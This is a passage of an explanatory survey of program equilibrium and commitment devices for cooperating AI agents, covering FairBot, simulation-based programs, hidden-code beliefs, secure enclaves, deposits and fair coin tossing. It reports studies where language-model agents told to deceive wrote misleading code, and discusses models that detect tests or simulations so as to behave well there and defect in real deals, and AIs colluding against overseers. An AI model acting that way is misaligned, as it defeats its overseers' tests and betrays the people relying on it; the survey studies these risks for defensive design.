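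The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for some statement C, it can also prove C. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so C would be true. The system can prove this from the text of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove C. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

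The theorem avoids the regress by using a statement that refers to itself. Logicians know how to construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate". The argument then has five steps:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. Combining L with the fact that L has a proof, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
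3. The FairBots would find this proof, so they would cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This is L itself, so L is now proved.
5. Since L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.

The argument never has to follow A's program reasoning about B's program reasoning about A's.

Two FairBots cooperate only because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same argument, two CUPODs each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

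A real program can't search forever, so Critch and colleagues limit the search to proofs of at most k characters. They use a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots still cooperate when k is large enough. Trying every text in alphabetical order would be hopeless, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10^148 texts of 100 characters. But the result does not depend on the order of the search, so programmers can put a likely proof first, and the programs could finish in a fraction of a second. B could also attach a suggested proof to its program, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

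B has good reason to write clear code, because FairBot defects against a cooperative program if it cannot find the proof in time.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator and earns 5, which is better for PrudentBot's owner but worse for the cooperator.

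### Cooperating after a simulation

A's program could also run B's program to see what it does. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

When two of these programs meet, A's may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain averages ten runs when ε = 0.1. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate.

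If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates with probability ε and defects otherwise. B's average payoff is then 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. B would get 3 by cooperating, so constant defection gives B no advantage as long as ε is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1, B gets only 1.4 by defecting.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. If B's program defects with probability q each time it runs, it may cooperate in A's simulation and then defect in the real game. B's average payoff is 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q². At ε = 1/2, B would get 3.125 by defecting half the time, more than the 3 it gets by always cooperating. ε must be at most 1/3 to make every rate of defection unprofitable.

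A smaller ε also reduces A's loss against a constant defector, where A's average payoff is 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 that FairBot guarantees. However, a smaller ε requires more simulation.

The method does not extend easily to three or more agents. Cooper and colleagues point out that if each program has to run two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. They solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go.

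### Whether the methods work together

A and B may not have chosen the same method. The main result of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) is that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program can all cooperate with one another. So can a variant of FairBot that needs to prove only that the other program will cooperate if the variant does. The argument for FairBot and the simulating program again uses Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would find it and cooperate, and the simulating program would copy FairBot, so by the theorem such a proof exists.

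CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others. PrudentBot and the simulating program can also fail to cooperate, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. PrudentBot therefore cannot prove that the simulating program would defect against one, so Oesterheld has it require only a minimum probability of defection. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates with the simulating program only if that minimum is 90% or less.

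The table gives A's average payoff with each program, assuming no limit on the length of proofs.

| A's program | Against an exact copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating program, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

### What a computer has checked

Handwritten arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified one proof system in full and used Lean to check their results about it. The work took about two months, and AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it, but people still have to confirm that the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

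The checked results include the two main facts about FairBot, that no program can exploit it and that two FairBots cooperate once the length limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues also settled, for their proof system, what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, a problem Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. In this proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument but could not be sure that the swap would carry over to the program that checks proofs.

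FairBot's name is therefore a little misleading. It gets 5 from CUPOD, which gets nothing for giving FairBot the benefit of the doubt.

The formal work also exposed an error by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. With a large enough limit on proof length, it actually defects against every program. A proof that it will defect would show that "I cooperate" is false, which makes the conditional true and so triggers the defection. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Three specialists had misjudged a program of only a few lines that they had written themselves, so being able to read code does not guarantee knowing what it will do.

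If PrudentBot has the same length limit for both of its searches, it may have to prove, within that limit, that another search of the same length finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough, so it is still unknown whether two PrudentBots would both cooperate or both defect. The same is true of PrudentBot and FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. With a library of eight programs, every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the starting populations did. These figures depend on which programs the researchers included. Cooperation is also not always good for everyone else, and the researchers worry mainly about AIs cooperating with each other against the people overseeing them.

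### From short programs to neural networks

All of this assumes that B runs the code it shows. If B shows the code of a FairBot but runs a program that always defects, A's FairBot finds a valid proof about the wrong program, cooperates and gets 0. A therefore needs an attestation or a proof of which program is running, and B must be unable to replace that program after reading A's.

How sure A must be depends on the stakes. Suppose A believes with probability s that B is really running the FairBot it showed. If A submits its own FairBot, it gets 3s on average. If it submits a program that always defects, it gets 1 whichever program B is running. So A should submit FairBot if s is above 1/3, well below the 80% it needs in its original bet.

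The theory also assumes that A can reason about B's code, but today's AI agents make decisions with neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that many sets of weights can represent the same behaviour, and that feeding one network's weights into another takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular networks, but if FairBot never finds a proof that a network will cooperate, it will defect against every network it meets.

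A's program can simulate B's without understanding how it works, so Cooper and colleagues favour simulation for programs that are hard to interpret. A's program would still have to run B's whole model, which the two agents could arrange to do inside a secure enclave. Even then, a model that can tell when it is being simulated could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real interaction.

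Lin and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by writing the agent's strategy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the other agent's code and writes the strategy in response. They report success in several simple coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. If A and B used this method, a short program would have sole control of the action that matters, such as releasing a payment, so A would have to understand that program but not the network that wrote it. This suits an exchange with simple conditions, but not work that requires judgement.

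### Language models that read each other's programs

Programs written by people have not been good at reading one another. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models can read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with nearly every name in the code replaced by a random string. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

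If o4-mini misjudged both kinds of program equally often, then at 88% accuracy its verdict of "cooperative" would multiply A's odds that the program is cooperative by about 7. Starting from even odds, A needs a factor of more than four, so the verdict would be enough. Newer models would probably do better. But the strategies came from a public library, where nobody had tried to hide what a program does, and the test covered only one simple opponent.

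Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game about collecting coins.

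Only the agents told to deceive regularly wrote misleading programs. They also made the most attempts at exploitation, but did not score much better than their opponents. Agents told to cooperate had moderate losses against the other two types and mostly defended themselves with countermeasures. GPT-4o, a language model, did the classifying and could see each agent's private plan as well as its code. A would have only the code, so it might miss deception that GPT-4o could recognise.

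One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction. It intended to include a decoy function with a harmless name and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program contained neither, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move was easy to see. A more careful programmer could have hidden the loop better, but misleading names and comments alone might not fool a good reader, since o4-mini's accuracy fell only a little when the names were meaningless.

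The games are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they may seem, because the programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit for Tat does not need to read any code, and it is little help to A if A and B will meet only once.

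In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of agents wrote their programs independently and played 20 rounds, in ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. Their programs were far more robust than CliqueBot, which would have defected whenever the texts differed. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on Tit for Tat, so reading the code may have contributed little. Neither agent was told to exploit the other.

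Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which of the three types of Kimi K2 agent would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Glass has players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. In each round, one player can share a sum of money equally or take all of it. A language model reads both strategies and decides whether the choosing player's strategy implies sharing or taking. Glass entered nine strategies, from always sharing to always taking, and paired each with every other and with itself. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided to share in 55 of the 81 cases. Sharing only with players who would share in return came first. Always taking came last, because only the unconditional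 sharer shared with it.

When two players would each share only if the other would, their strategies allow both to share or both to take. FairBot needs Löb's theorem to resolve this circularity, whereas the judge simply decided that they would share. However, a language model can misread a strategy. Glass's scoring values each extra unit less than the one before, so for a sum of 60, receiving a share is worth about five times what the giver loses. A cooperative player that the judge mistakes for a selfish one therefore loses much more than it could gain by being selfish in a single round. Glass also banned secret handshakes, and none of the nine strategies was designed to mislead the judge, whereas A would have to worry that B's was.

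## Commitments when the other agent's code stays hidden

FairBot and similar agents need to read the other agent's program, but B has good reasons to keep its code private. A may know only how B answered some questions, or which company trained B. Whether that is enough for cooperation depends largely on whether B could change its behaviour without changing anything A sees.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

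Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to cases where B's code stays hidden. A's program receives a belief instead of B's code. The belief lists the programs that B may have submitted and gives each a probability. A transparency map determines which belief A's program receives for each program that B could submit. At one extreme, the belief identifies B's program with certainty. At the other, the belief is the same whatever B submits, so it gives no information about which program B chose.

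When B's code is hidden, FairBot needs a new rule. It adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution level. Suppose A's program is this version of FairBot, and it assigns 70% probability to B's program being a FairBot and 30% to it being a program that always defects. A's program cooperates if its caution level is 0.6 and defects if it is 0.8. Other agents can exploit this version, because B's real program may be the one that always defects.

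B has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to A but takes any action B chooses. More exactly, for any program B might submit, any belief about A that the program might receive, and any action, there is another program that takes that action when it receives that belief and leaves A's belief about B unchanged.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that neither agent chooses at random, and a Nash equilibrium is an outcome where neither could gain by changing only its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

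Suppose A's and B's programs cooperate with each other and each agent gets 3. If B switches to a program that defects but looks the same to A, A's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates. B then gets 5, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which one agent's action is not its best reply to the other's. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium can still occur, because if both programs ignore their inputs and play the equilibrium actions, neither agent has a reason to switch.

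One hidden agent is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only B can deviate undetected, B defects in any pure equilibrium, so A does better by defecting too.

If A's belief rests only on B's answers to test questions, a B that recognises tests can defect in the actual interaction without changing those answers, so A cannot detect the deviation. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness and conclude that tests deter cheating only if B cannot tell them from the actual interaction.

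Suppose A mixes nine tests with one real deal, and B cannot tell which is which. A cooperates in the deal only if B cooperates in all nine tests. If B defects in one of the ten at random, it has a one-in-ten chance of picking the deal and getting 5. Otherwise it fails a test, so A defects in the deal while B cooperates, and B gets 0. B averages 0.5, far less than the 3 it gets by cooperating every time.

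We can conclude little from the theorem about the cases in between, where A can detect some of B's deviations but not others. Duclaux and colleagues simulated these cases with eight short programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. One set of signals was based on how similarly two programs behave, and the other on how similar their code is.

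At each caution level, full cooperation was an equilibrium when transparency was at or above a threshold. For a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation was an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

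A can learn a lot from a small hint when there are only eight candidates, so these thresholds don't indicate how much A needs to know about a neural network. The figures also rest on an assumption about how two pairs of the programs would play, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### Proving a hidden rule, and reading a noisy signal

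B can keep its code secret and still give up the ability to deviate undetected, provided A learns how B will respond in this deal. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) shows how a seller can do something similar. The seller commits cryptographically to a hidden set of sales rules and proves in zero knowledge that they have a promised property, such as giving buyers no reason to lie about what they would pay. After the sale, the seller proves that the outcome followed from those rules.

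The older solution was to trust a go-between, who could leak the secret. Goethe once left his secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. B could do without a go-between by committing to a hidden rule for the deal, proving that the rule cooperates whenever A's does, and later proving that its action followed the rule. A would learn nothing about how B treats anyone else. This method works much better for a short rule than for a neural network.

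Without such a proof, A has to rely on signals that may contain errors. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of committing first. This happens because, if A is confident that B will keep its commitment, A will blame a bad reading on noise and respond as though B had kept it. B can then break the commitment without changing A's response. A can avoid this by binding itself in advance to respond to the reading, whatever it believes caused it.

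### Cooperating on a measure of similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that bind themselves in this way and see only one number, which measures how differently the two agents make the present decision. Each agent's policy is to cooperate if that number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise.

In their example, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose B lowers its threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The reported difference is now at least 0.25, so B cooperates half the time and A three-quarters of the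 time. B then averages 2.75, down from 3.

The result depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator yields 5, as in the games above, the same change gives B an average of 3.125, and the arrangement fails. Shrinking the noise and the thresholds together does not help, because B's rate of defection still rises twice as fast as A's. A measure that reacts more strongly would help. If it counted the gap between the thresholds twice, B would average only 2.625.

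Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, one number can support every outcome that full access to the other agent's code can support. Their measure is 0 if both agents submitted exactly the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. CliqueBot makes the same comparison, but here a third party could make it without showing either agent the other's policy. If the number is the same whatever the agents submit, only the equilibria of the original game remain.

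Agents do not easily learn to reach these equilibria. When Oesterheld and colleagues randomly initialized two policies and trained each to do its best against the other, the policies generally ended up defecting. Pairs of policies that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

A and B would still need someone to measure the right kind of similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a mediator, or agents that can see they share a code base. But two copies of one model can have different hidden instructions. If B can add the line "defect in this deal" to its instructions without changing the measured similarity, A can't detect the change.

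### Revealing a secret only to an agent that is bound

Even agents that can make binding promises may fail to agree because one of them has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

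Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 in a war, whoever wins. Country 2 wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak, so it will accept a share of 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. If country 1 offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when country 2 is weak but averages only 0.1 from a war when country 2 is strong. The low offer is better for country 1 if the chance of a weak opponent is more than one in three. But if country 1 makes that offer and country 2 is strong, they go to war and lose a total of 0.2.

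Country 2 could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also see the weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows only that the weak point is in one of two places, and it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know the right place and attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer war to being inspected.

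DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a commitment device that controls both its actions and what it reveals, and that can respond to the other side's device. Country 2's device lets the inspectors in only if country 1's device rules out the sneak attack and accepts a fair split. If country 2 has a strong army, it might take 0.8 and leave country 1 with 0.2, and both would do better than in a war.

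They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. The devices share secrets among the agents that keep the agreement but not with one that deviates, because a deviator who knew the others' secrets might escape the punishment.

Exact devices share CliqueBot's weakness of working only with the agreed partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program so that it decides what to disclose as well as how to act. An agent can gain by deviating from this program, but by at most the highest payoff in the game times (1 − ε)^−2 − 1, where ε is again the small probability that ends the simulations. If that payoff is 5, the limit is 0.10 for ε = 0.01 and 1.17 for ε = 0.1.

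The theory assumes that no agent can disclose anything false. A can't check B's values the way inspectors count tanks, so conditional disclosure is more useful for documents, records and other secrets that A can check once it sees them. A must also be able to read B's device without reading the secrets stored beside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

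### Inspecting information without keeping it

Selling a secret raises a similar problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-disclosure agreement that hardware enforces. The buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a secure enclave, where the seller's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain. The enclave releases the invention and the payment together if both agents accept, and deletes the session if either refuses.

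Suppose an invention is worth 0.8 with the buyer's investment and 0.4 if the seller develops it alone. Outside the enclave, a buyer who sees the invention can take it without paying, so the seller reveals nothing and gets 0.4. Inside the enclave, the agents split the extra 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 and each ends up 0.2 better off.

Stephenson and colleagues argue that this can work better than proving selected facts about the invention. A buyer who learns only that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel may assume it is a forklift when it is an elephant. The buyer needs to know what the invention is to know which questions to ask, and A has the same problem when it chooses a predicate to check. Proving a fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, the news alone that a nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes.

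The agents inside the enclave may make mistakes, but the buyer can limit the damage with a budget cap, and the seller's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one calculation, where the seller's share was 60%, a budget cap raised the largest payment error the buyer could tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6. The agents may also be wrong about whether they are in an enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) gives a language model the role of the seller's agent and tells it that the enclave is tamper-proof. A dishonest host could supply the same text without an enclave, so the agent should have a valid attestation before it reveals anything.

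The enclave must also be secure enough for the secret it holds. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each has an independent chance p of being caught and the penalty is C, their formula treats the secret as safe up to a value of kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k. (A formula printed just before it gives a different limit, apparently by mistake.) With three providers, a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of catching each one, the limit is 210. With a 1% chance, it is about 0.9. The lower limit may be more realistic if the attacker owns the machine and can read its memory without leaving a trace.

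Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat forgetting itself as a commitment. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and that others can see someone has taken, and they suggest enclaves as a real version for AI agents. Two countries in a dispute could each send a general to inspect the other's forces. The generals would negotiate and then forget what they saw. This would remove the knowledge needed for a sneak attack, instead of forbidding the attack as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices would.

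An agent may even gain by forgetting. Schlegel and Sun borrow an example from Dai in which a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A shop that remembers the customer will raise its price after a sale, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shop that visibly forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and averages 0.5 in total.

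Deletion does not erase copies made beforehand or prevent A from drawing inferences from the decision it leaves with. Forgetting can also weaken a deterrent. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a stubborn seller cannot wear down a carpet buyer who visibly forgets how long they have been haggling. Punishment for cheating also depends on memory, so A and B should agree that the enclave will keep any record of a broken promise.

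### Promises backed by penalties

A and B can also penalize cheating instead of inspecting each other's programs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which each agent proposes an action and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds only if everyone commits. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma without either agent having to see the other's code. In the paper's simulations, the environment enforces the commitments, but real agents need another way to enforce them.

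*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by looking at what happened. Courts or the loss of a good reputation can enforce these promises, regardless of how the agent made its decision. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think being checkable in this way is close to necessary for any outsider to enforce a promise.

A deposit is the simplest penalty. Suppose B would gain 2 by cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma (5 instead of 3) and has a 40% chance of being caught. If B forfeits a deposit of D when caught, cheating is worth 2 − 0.4D on average. A deposit of 5 reduces this to zero, and a larger one makes cheating a loss for B on average.

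If 5% of honest deals also look like cheating, mistaken accusations raise the required deposit to about 5.7 and cost an honest B 0.29 per deal on average. A should not be the judge if it receives the forfeited deposit, since it could then gain by accusing B falsely.

A deposit gives A evidence about B's incentives, not its values. An agent that would never cheat and an agent that cheats whenever it expects to gain will each put down 5 and behave well. If the next deal offers a gain of 3 from cheating and the deposit stays at 5, the second agent will cheat, because it expects to come out 1 ahead. A would have had no warning of this from the first deal.

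Future business can serve the same purpose as a deposit. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each defects forever once the other has defected. Let w be the weight that B gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cooperation is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if w is 0.5 or more. If w is instead the chance of another round, 0.5 means that the agents expect to play two rounds in all.

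As Schlegel and Sun note, reputation needs patient players and accurate monitoring. B's patience is part of its values, so A cannot observe it directly. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies when the threat of lasting punishment can still support cooperation between players who do not know how patient the other is. If A is more patient, it can gain from trying cooperation even when B is less likely to be patient. Suppose B either starts by cooperating and is patient enough to continue, or always defects. If A values the next round at 0.9 times the current one, it gains by trying cooperation even if there is only a 6% chance that B is the patient kind. If A values the next round at 0.6 times the current one, the chance has to be at least 50%.

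### Harm that no penalty covers

A penalty deters B only if A has some chance of catching it. If B would gain 2 by cheating, the deposit has to be 2 divided by the chance of catching B, so a 10% chance requires 20 and a 1% chance requires 200. In repeated play, if A catches each act of cheating with probability p, B's weight on the future must be at least 1/(1 + p), which is 0.71 when p is 40% and 0.91 when it is 10%. If B can sell A's data with no risk of A finding out, no deposit or amount of patience will deter it. This is another undetectable deviation, but in what B does after the deal rather than in its program.

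Permanent punishment also means that one false alarm ends cooperation for good. If 5% of honest rounds look like cheating, cooperation lasts only 20 rounds on average. A could punish for a limited time instead, but then B would have less to lose by cheating.

Some gains from cheating are too large to deter. If B's weight on the future is 0.9 and A is sure to detect cheating, the cooperation that B would lose is worth 18, so B will cheat as soon as it can gain more than that, whatever its record. To deter cheating for a gain of a million, with a 40% chance of detection, B would have to deposit 2.5 million, which it may not have. If cheating would also let B seize the deposit or disable whoever enforces the penalty, no deposit is large enough. Cooperation also breaks down if both agents can foresee the final round. Nothing deters cheating in that round, whatever happened in the round before,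 so nothing deters cheating in the round before either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first.

A bad record also does little harm to an agent that can discard it. If B loses only 0.5 by returning under a new name, then being caught loses it 0.5 rather than the value of all its future business. A can demand a deposit of 5 from every newcomer, or begin with tasks too small to be worth cheating on, but these measures also burden honest newcomers. The problem is worse with software, because an owner can run many copies of a model under different names and let one cheat. A could attach the record to the owner instead of the model, if it can reliably identify the owner.

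## Two-way checks between AIs that distrust each other

Suppose B risks as much by trusting A as A does by trusting B. Each agent is then both prover and verifier, and neither wants to reveal anything to a partner that may walk away. A combined protocol could run like this:

1. A and B agree on the predicate each must satisfy, the program that scores the answers, the kinds of question allowed and the number of attempts.
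2. Each commits cryptographically to its weights and instructions, and to a large pool of questions for the other.
3. They generate a random number together, which picks 300 questions from each pool.
4. Each answers the other's questions and proves its answers in zero knowledge, or both send their models and questions to a secure enclave.
5. Both verdicts come out together.
6. If both pass, each lodges a deposit, which it forfeits if the other catches it cheating.
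7. Each does its part of the deal and attaches a proof or an attestation to every action.

The order of steps 2 and 3 stops either agent from preparing for its questions. The random draw also protects the agent under test. If one in every 1,000 of A's questions probes for B's reservation price, A cannot choose to ask those questions, and a draw of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including any. Questions left out of the draw stay secret, so A can use them later.

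Proving yes-or-no answers is already practical. With FlashProve, an agent that has committed to its weights could prove 300 of them in under an hour, and both agents can work at the same time. But a two-way check is more likely than a one-way check to reject honest agents, because both must pass. If an honest agent passes 92% of the time, two honest agents both pass only about 85% of the time.

### Who goes first

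The commitments can come in either order because they reveal nothing useful. The random number is harder to generate fairly. In Manuel Blum's method for tossing a coin by telephone, B commits to a random bit, A replies with another bit, and B then reveals its bit by opening the commitment. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither agent can steer the result, but B learns it first and can refuse to reveal its bit if the result is unfavorable.

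No exchange of messages removes this advantage completely. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that in any two-party coin-flipping protocol with a fixed number of rounds, one side can bias the result by quitting early.

The proof uses the fallback bit that each agent needs in case the other goes silent. Before any messages, the two fallback bits are independent, so if both are fair, they match half the time. By the end they must always match. A protocol with r rounds has 2r messages, so at least one message raises the chance of a match by 1/(4r) or more. The agent about to send that message looks at its own fallback bit. If the bit is the value it wants, it sends the message, which makes the other agent's bit more likely to match, and then quits. Otherwise, it quits without sending. The biases from aiming for 0 and aiming for 1 add up to at least 1/(4r), so one of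 them is at least 1/(8r). The cheater needs little computing power, since it only runs the honest program and chooses when to stop.

If the fallback bits may be unfair, the lower bound on bias is 1/(8r + 2). Moran, Naor and Segev came close to it in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, with a protocol whose bias is about 1/(4r) when r is large. Their protocol has a special round whose position is secret. A cheater who stops before that round has learned nothing about the result, and stopping after it changes nothing. With 1,000 rounds, the bias is roughly 0.025%.

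When A and B are only choosing test questions, they can avoid the problem by treating any agent that quits as having failed. They must apply this rule strictly, because otherwise B could keep quitting until it gets questions it can pass. A model that fails one question in 100 has about a 5% chance of answering 300 correctly. If B is such a model and can try each draw in private, blame a dropped connection and ask for another, it will find a draw it can pass after about 20 attempts on average. A and B should therefore make their deposits before the random draw instead of after the verdicts, so that an agent that quits loses its deposit. A could also pretend that B went silent, so they need to send their messages through a log that neither can block or edit.

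Releasing the verdicts is a case of fair exchange, in which two parties swap things and neither can gain an advantage by cheating. A general method for fair exchange would also produce a fair coin toss, because each agent could supply a random bit and both would learn at the same time whether the bits differ. Cleve's theorem rules out such a coin toss. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) accordingly reports that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party.

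The harm one agent can do by quitting early depends on what the two are exchanging. If A quits after reading B's verdict, B has wasted the effort of a test and revealed one bit of information, but if A leaves with B's data or money, B may lose the whole value of the deal. The agents can split a payment of 100 units into 100 instalments, so that an agent gains at most 1 unit by quitting, but they cannot split up an act such as shutting down a rival project.

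Secure hardware can replace the third party. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr proved that two parties can compute any joint result fairly if both have secure processors with trusted clocks. If only one party has such a processor, fair computation is impossible in general, but the two can still toss a coin fairly.

Whoever holds a machine can cut its connection, and the clocks limit what they gain by doing so. Suppose the program in each enclave has both verdicts but is set to release them only after 2^60 seconds, or about 37 billion years. The two enclaves then take turns halving the wait, each confirming the other's last step. If B cuts the connection partway, its enclave is at most one halving ahead, so A waits at most about twice as long as B.

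Agents without such hardware need someone to hold the verdicts and release them at the same time. This takes much less trust than judging whether work is good enough, as some escrow services for AI agents do. The security survey *SoK* (2026) warns that a provider could bribe the judge, secretly act as the judge, flood the pool of judges with fake identities, or add a malicious judge to it.

### Whose machine, and whose test

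If B controls the machine on which A tests it, B may be able to read A's questions and forge the result. If A controls the machine, A may be able to copy B's weights. Each could test the other on its own hardware, so that if one stole the other's weights, the victim could retaliate in kind. But this deters theft only if the victim finds out, which is hard because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

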